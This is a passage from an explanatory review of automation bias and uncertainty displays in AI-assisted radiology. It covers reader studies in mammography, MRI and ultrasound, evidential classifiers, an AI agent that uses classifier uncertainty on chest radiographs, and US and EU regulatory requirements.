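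*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, who used a commercial product made by Lunit. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. The software marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. On 14 cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

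For 14 healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, possibly because they took a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked for recall without AI. After the software put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two readers still marked it for recall.

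The experiment was designed so that the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, so it cannot show the software's overall effect. The AI reading also always came second. But the result on the missed cancers points to a problem for any system that withholds predictions. With Lunit's software, an unmarked image means every region scored below 10. If an evidential system also left images unmarked when it had too little evidence to decide, a reader could mistake "unable to judge" for "nothing suspicious".

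Experience protected readers better against AI errors in a smaller study of MRI scans for brain aneurysms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

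RSNA reports that in a study led by Jessie Gommers, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent longer looking at the regions that contained lesions, while their reading time did not change measurably. Gommers told AuntMinnie that the group is now using eye-tracking to study how radiologists search an image when the AI is uncertain.

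### When readers see the machine's confidence

Dratsch suggested to RSNA that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. The few experiments that have tried something similar are small, and most were not designed to isolate the effect of showing that information.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was correct about 81% of the time. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with its probabilities and increasingly detailed displays of the tumour's location. When the AI's top probability was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no probability.

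The abstract also reports that high confidence led to overreliance and lower accuracy, but the published accuracy figures look wrong. The last column gives the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) that each pair of figures implies.

| AI's confidence | Change in clinicians' accuracy | p-value | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | −0.087 | 0.675 | 0.21 |
| 90% or higher | −0.015 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

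The standard errors of two groups of broadly similar size should not differ thirtyfold. If the table has swapped either the two changes or the two p-values, both standard errors would be about 0.04. In that case, one group's accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points, but the table does not show which group it was. A fall with low confidence might only mean that those images were harder. The displays were also shown in a fixed order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results.

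*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an uncertainty score alongside a diagnosis. The score measures the error when a network reconstructs an image from the features it used for classification, with more weight on the parts that mattered most to the prediction. Five medical experts saw nine blood cell images, each with the network's prediction and its uncertainty. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with the wrong ones in 12 of 30 answers.

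The score did not prevent overreliance, but it may have reduced it. This is uncertain because no expert judged the same images without the score. The score was low for half of the wrong predictions, so it encouraged experts to trust them. When the experts then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty, their confidence generally moved in the right direction, except on wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where the effect was mixed.

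*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, an earlier mammography study, showed radiologists a certainty value together with a heatmap of suspicious areas. The paper acknowledges that its results cannot show the effect of the certainty value alone.

In two further experiments, clinicians saw uncertainty maps for outlines drawn by software. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines on spinal MRI. With the maps, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 without them, and took 38.6 seconds per review instead of 45.2. Trust rose most among resident physicians. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), four radiation oncologists also worked faster with the maps and tended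 not to edit the outline where uncertainty looked low.

Both time savings are useful if low uncertainty means the outline is right. If it does not, doctors will leave the errors with the lowest uncertainty uncorrected. Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of success unless accuracy improves too.

### What an evidential display would add

An evidential classifier could show a radiologist both a probability and the uncertainty value u for each finding. Brief searches of PubMed and arXiv found no test of such a display with clinicians, which is weak evidence that none exists. Wang and colleagues compared their own method with others, including an evidential classifier, but did not show the experts that classifier's uncertainty values.

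The first difficulty is that the probability and the uncertainty, u, are not independent. With 2 units of evidence for a finding and none against, the probability is 0.75 and u is 0.5. The formula has already lowered the probability to allow for the missing evidence. A radiologist who sees "75%, uncertainty 50%" and lowers the 75% to 60% makes that allowance twice. This resembles the mistake in the chest radiograph experiment, where readers treated two related signals as separate.

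Showing the belief masses instead might help. The same output would read 50% for the finding, 0% against and 50% undecided. These add up to 100% and need no further discounting for uncertainty, but clinicians may find them harder to combine with what they know about the patient.

The numbers can also seem to contradict each other, because a clinician may read a low u as a reason to trust the prediction even when a probability near 0.5 favors neither class. A display could replace both numbers with a short reason, such as "little evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Interviews in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) offer some support for this, as cardiac critical care clinicians' trust seemed to depend more on seeing where the uncertainty came from than on how large it was. However, training with the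 full penalty also gives ambiguous images little evidence, so the stated reason could be wrong.

Radiologists seem to want some measure of confidence. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a set of interviews about chest radiograph software, they named a heatmap and a confidence level for each finding as the most essential features, though one cared mainly about the heatmap and "only a little" about the confidence level.

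MERIT could give an opinion for each patch of the liver, which a doctor could then correct. Suppose the nine patches together supply 12 units of evidence for cirrhosis and 4 against, and the whole-liver view supplies 2 for each. With equal base rates, Dempster's rule combines these into 26 units for and 10 against, giving a 0.71 probability of cirrhosis. If the doctor sees that 8 of the 12 units come from a patch containing a surgical scar and removes them, the combined evidence becomes 10 units on each side and the probability falls to 0.50.

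The patches overlap, so the scar would probably appear in several of them and in the whole-liver view, and the doctor would have to correct each one. Doctors might also check only the patches with high uncertainty, as the radiation oncologists tended to do with outlines. They could then easily miss a scar that the network misclassified as fibrosis with low uncertainty.

### An AI agent as the reader

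Software may also pass its uncertainty to another AI system. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* tested this using GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, as a decision-support agent for 500 chest radiograph cases. For each of eight findings, the agent either accepted the classifier's answer or asked for a further step, such as a second reading by a radiologist or a CT scan.

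The agent received either the classifier's prediction alone or the prediction with its Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty. In each case it got either the raw numbers or a flag marking the finding as "elevated risk" or "normal". A small statistical model produced the flag by estimating the risk of error from the available numbers and applying a cut-off chosen on separate images.

The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when shown the raw prediction and uncertainty, and 79% when shown the flag. Much of this benefit came from the format, since a flag based on the prediction alone also helped the agent catch 11 percentage points more errors than the raw prediction did. The uncertainty itself added less, raising the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.74 to 0.77.

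On the half of the findings with higher uncertainty, the agent accepted a wrong answer 8.5% of the time with the raw numbers and 2.7% with the flag. With the flag, it also asked for a further step on 84% of these findings instead of 66%, so part of the improvement came from accepting fewer answers. Of the answers it accepted, about 25% were wrong with the raw numbers and 17% with the flag. The experiment did not account for the cost of the extra scans and readings, and no clinicians took part.

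A flag could combine an evidential classifier's probability and u in the same way. Readers would then not have to reconcile the two numbers, but the developer or the hospital would choose the cut-off instead of them.

### Radiologists' own hedging

Radiologists express uncertainty in words such as "possible" and "cannot be excluded". A model's uncertainty might be easier for them to interpret if it were uncertain about the same patients as they are. Manzo and Ive (2025), in *Hesitation is defeat?*, examined whether the two agree for fluid in the lungs (oedema), using the large MIMIC-CXR collection. Their model read the text of the reports, not the images, and they estimated the radiologists' uncertainty with two rule-based programs that detect hedging.

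Manzo and Ive reported a correlation of 0.85 between the model's total uncertainty and the reports that one of the labelling programs had marked uncertain. The training method largely explains this correlation. About a fifth of the training reports had the label "uncertain", and Manzo and Ive replaced each of these labels at random with "positive" or "negative". A model trained this way will learn to give such reports probabilities near 0.5. When they labelled all the uncertain reports positive instead, the correlation fell to 0.03.

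They also compared the model's uncertainty with disagreement between the two programs. The programs disagreed on 3.6% of reports before the random relabelling and 10.8% after it. If each program's uncertain labels were randomized separately, most of the disagreements after relabelling were due to chance.

The study therefore provides little evidence on whether an image classifier and a radiologist are uncertain about the same radiographs. The benchmark by Baur and colleagues tests this more directly because its classifiers take the images as input, and their uncertainty barely picked out the hedged findings.

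Even perfectly matched wording would not show how much evidence supports a probability, which is part of what u is meant to convey. In Agarwal and colleagues' interface, for example, "possible" covers probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7, whatever the amount of evidence.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

According to Agarwal and colleagues, most AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) support a doctor's decision and do not act alone. How well a tool works therefore depends partly on how the doctor reading the image responds to the display. US rules for software that helps diagnose suspected cancers reflect this by requiring manufacturers to test whether it improves readers' performance.

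In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA also asks for confidence intervals around performance estimates. These intervals show how precisely a study measured average accuracy, but not whether the result for an individual scan is unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues add that the FDA often accepts the combined opinion of several experts as the reference answer. If that opinion is reduced to a single yes or no, a device gets no credit for being uncertain about images on which the experts disagreed.

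The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs outside assessment. Their manufacturers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use and design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. Neither law requires an uncertainty value for each image.

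The AI Act as passed applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the amended text for the current date.

None of the studies of evidential classifiers described so far documents the method's use in an authorised device. A product could use it without advertising it, since a suspicion score on a screen does not show how the software calculated it. Only a search of the authorisation records could show whether any authorised device uses the method.
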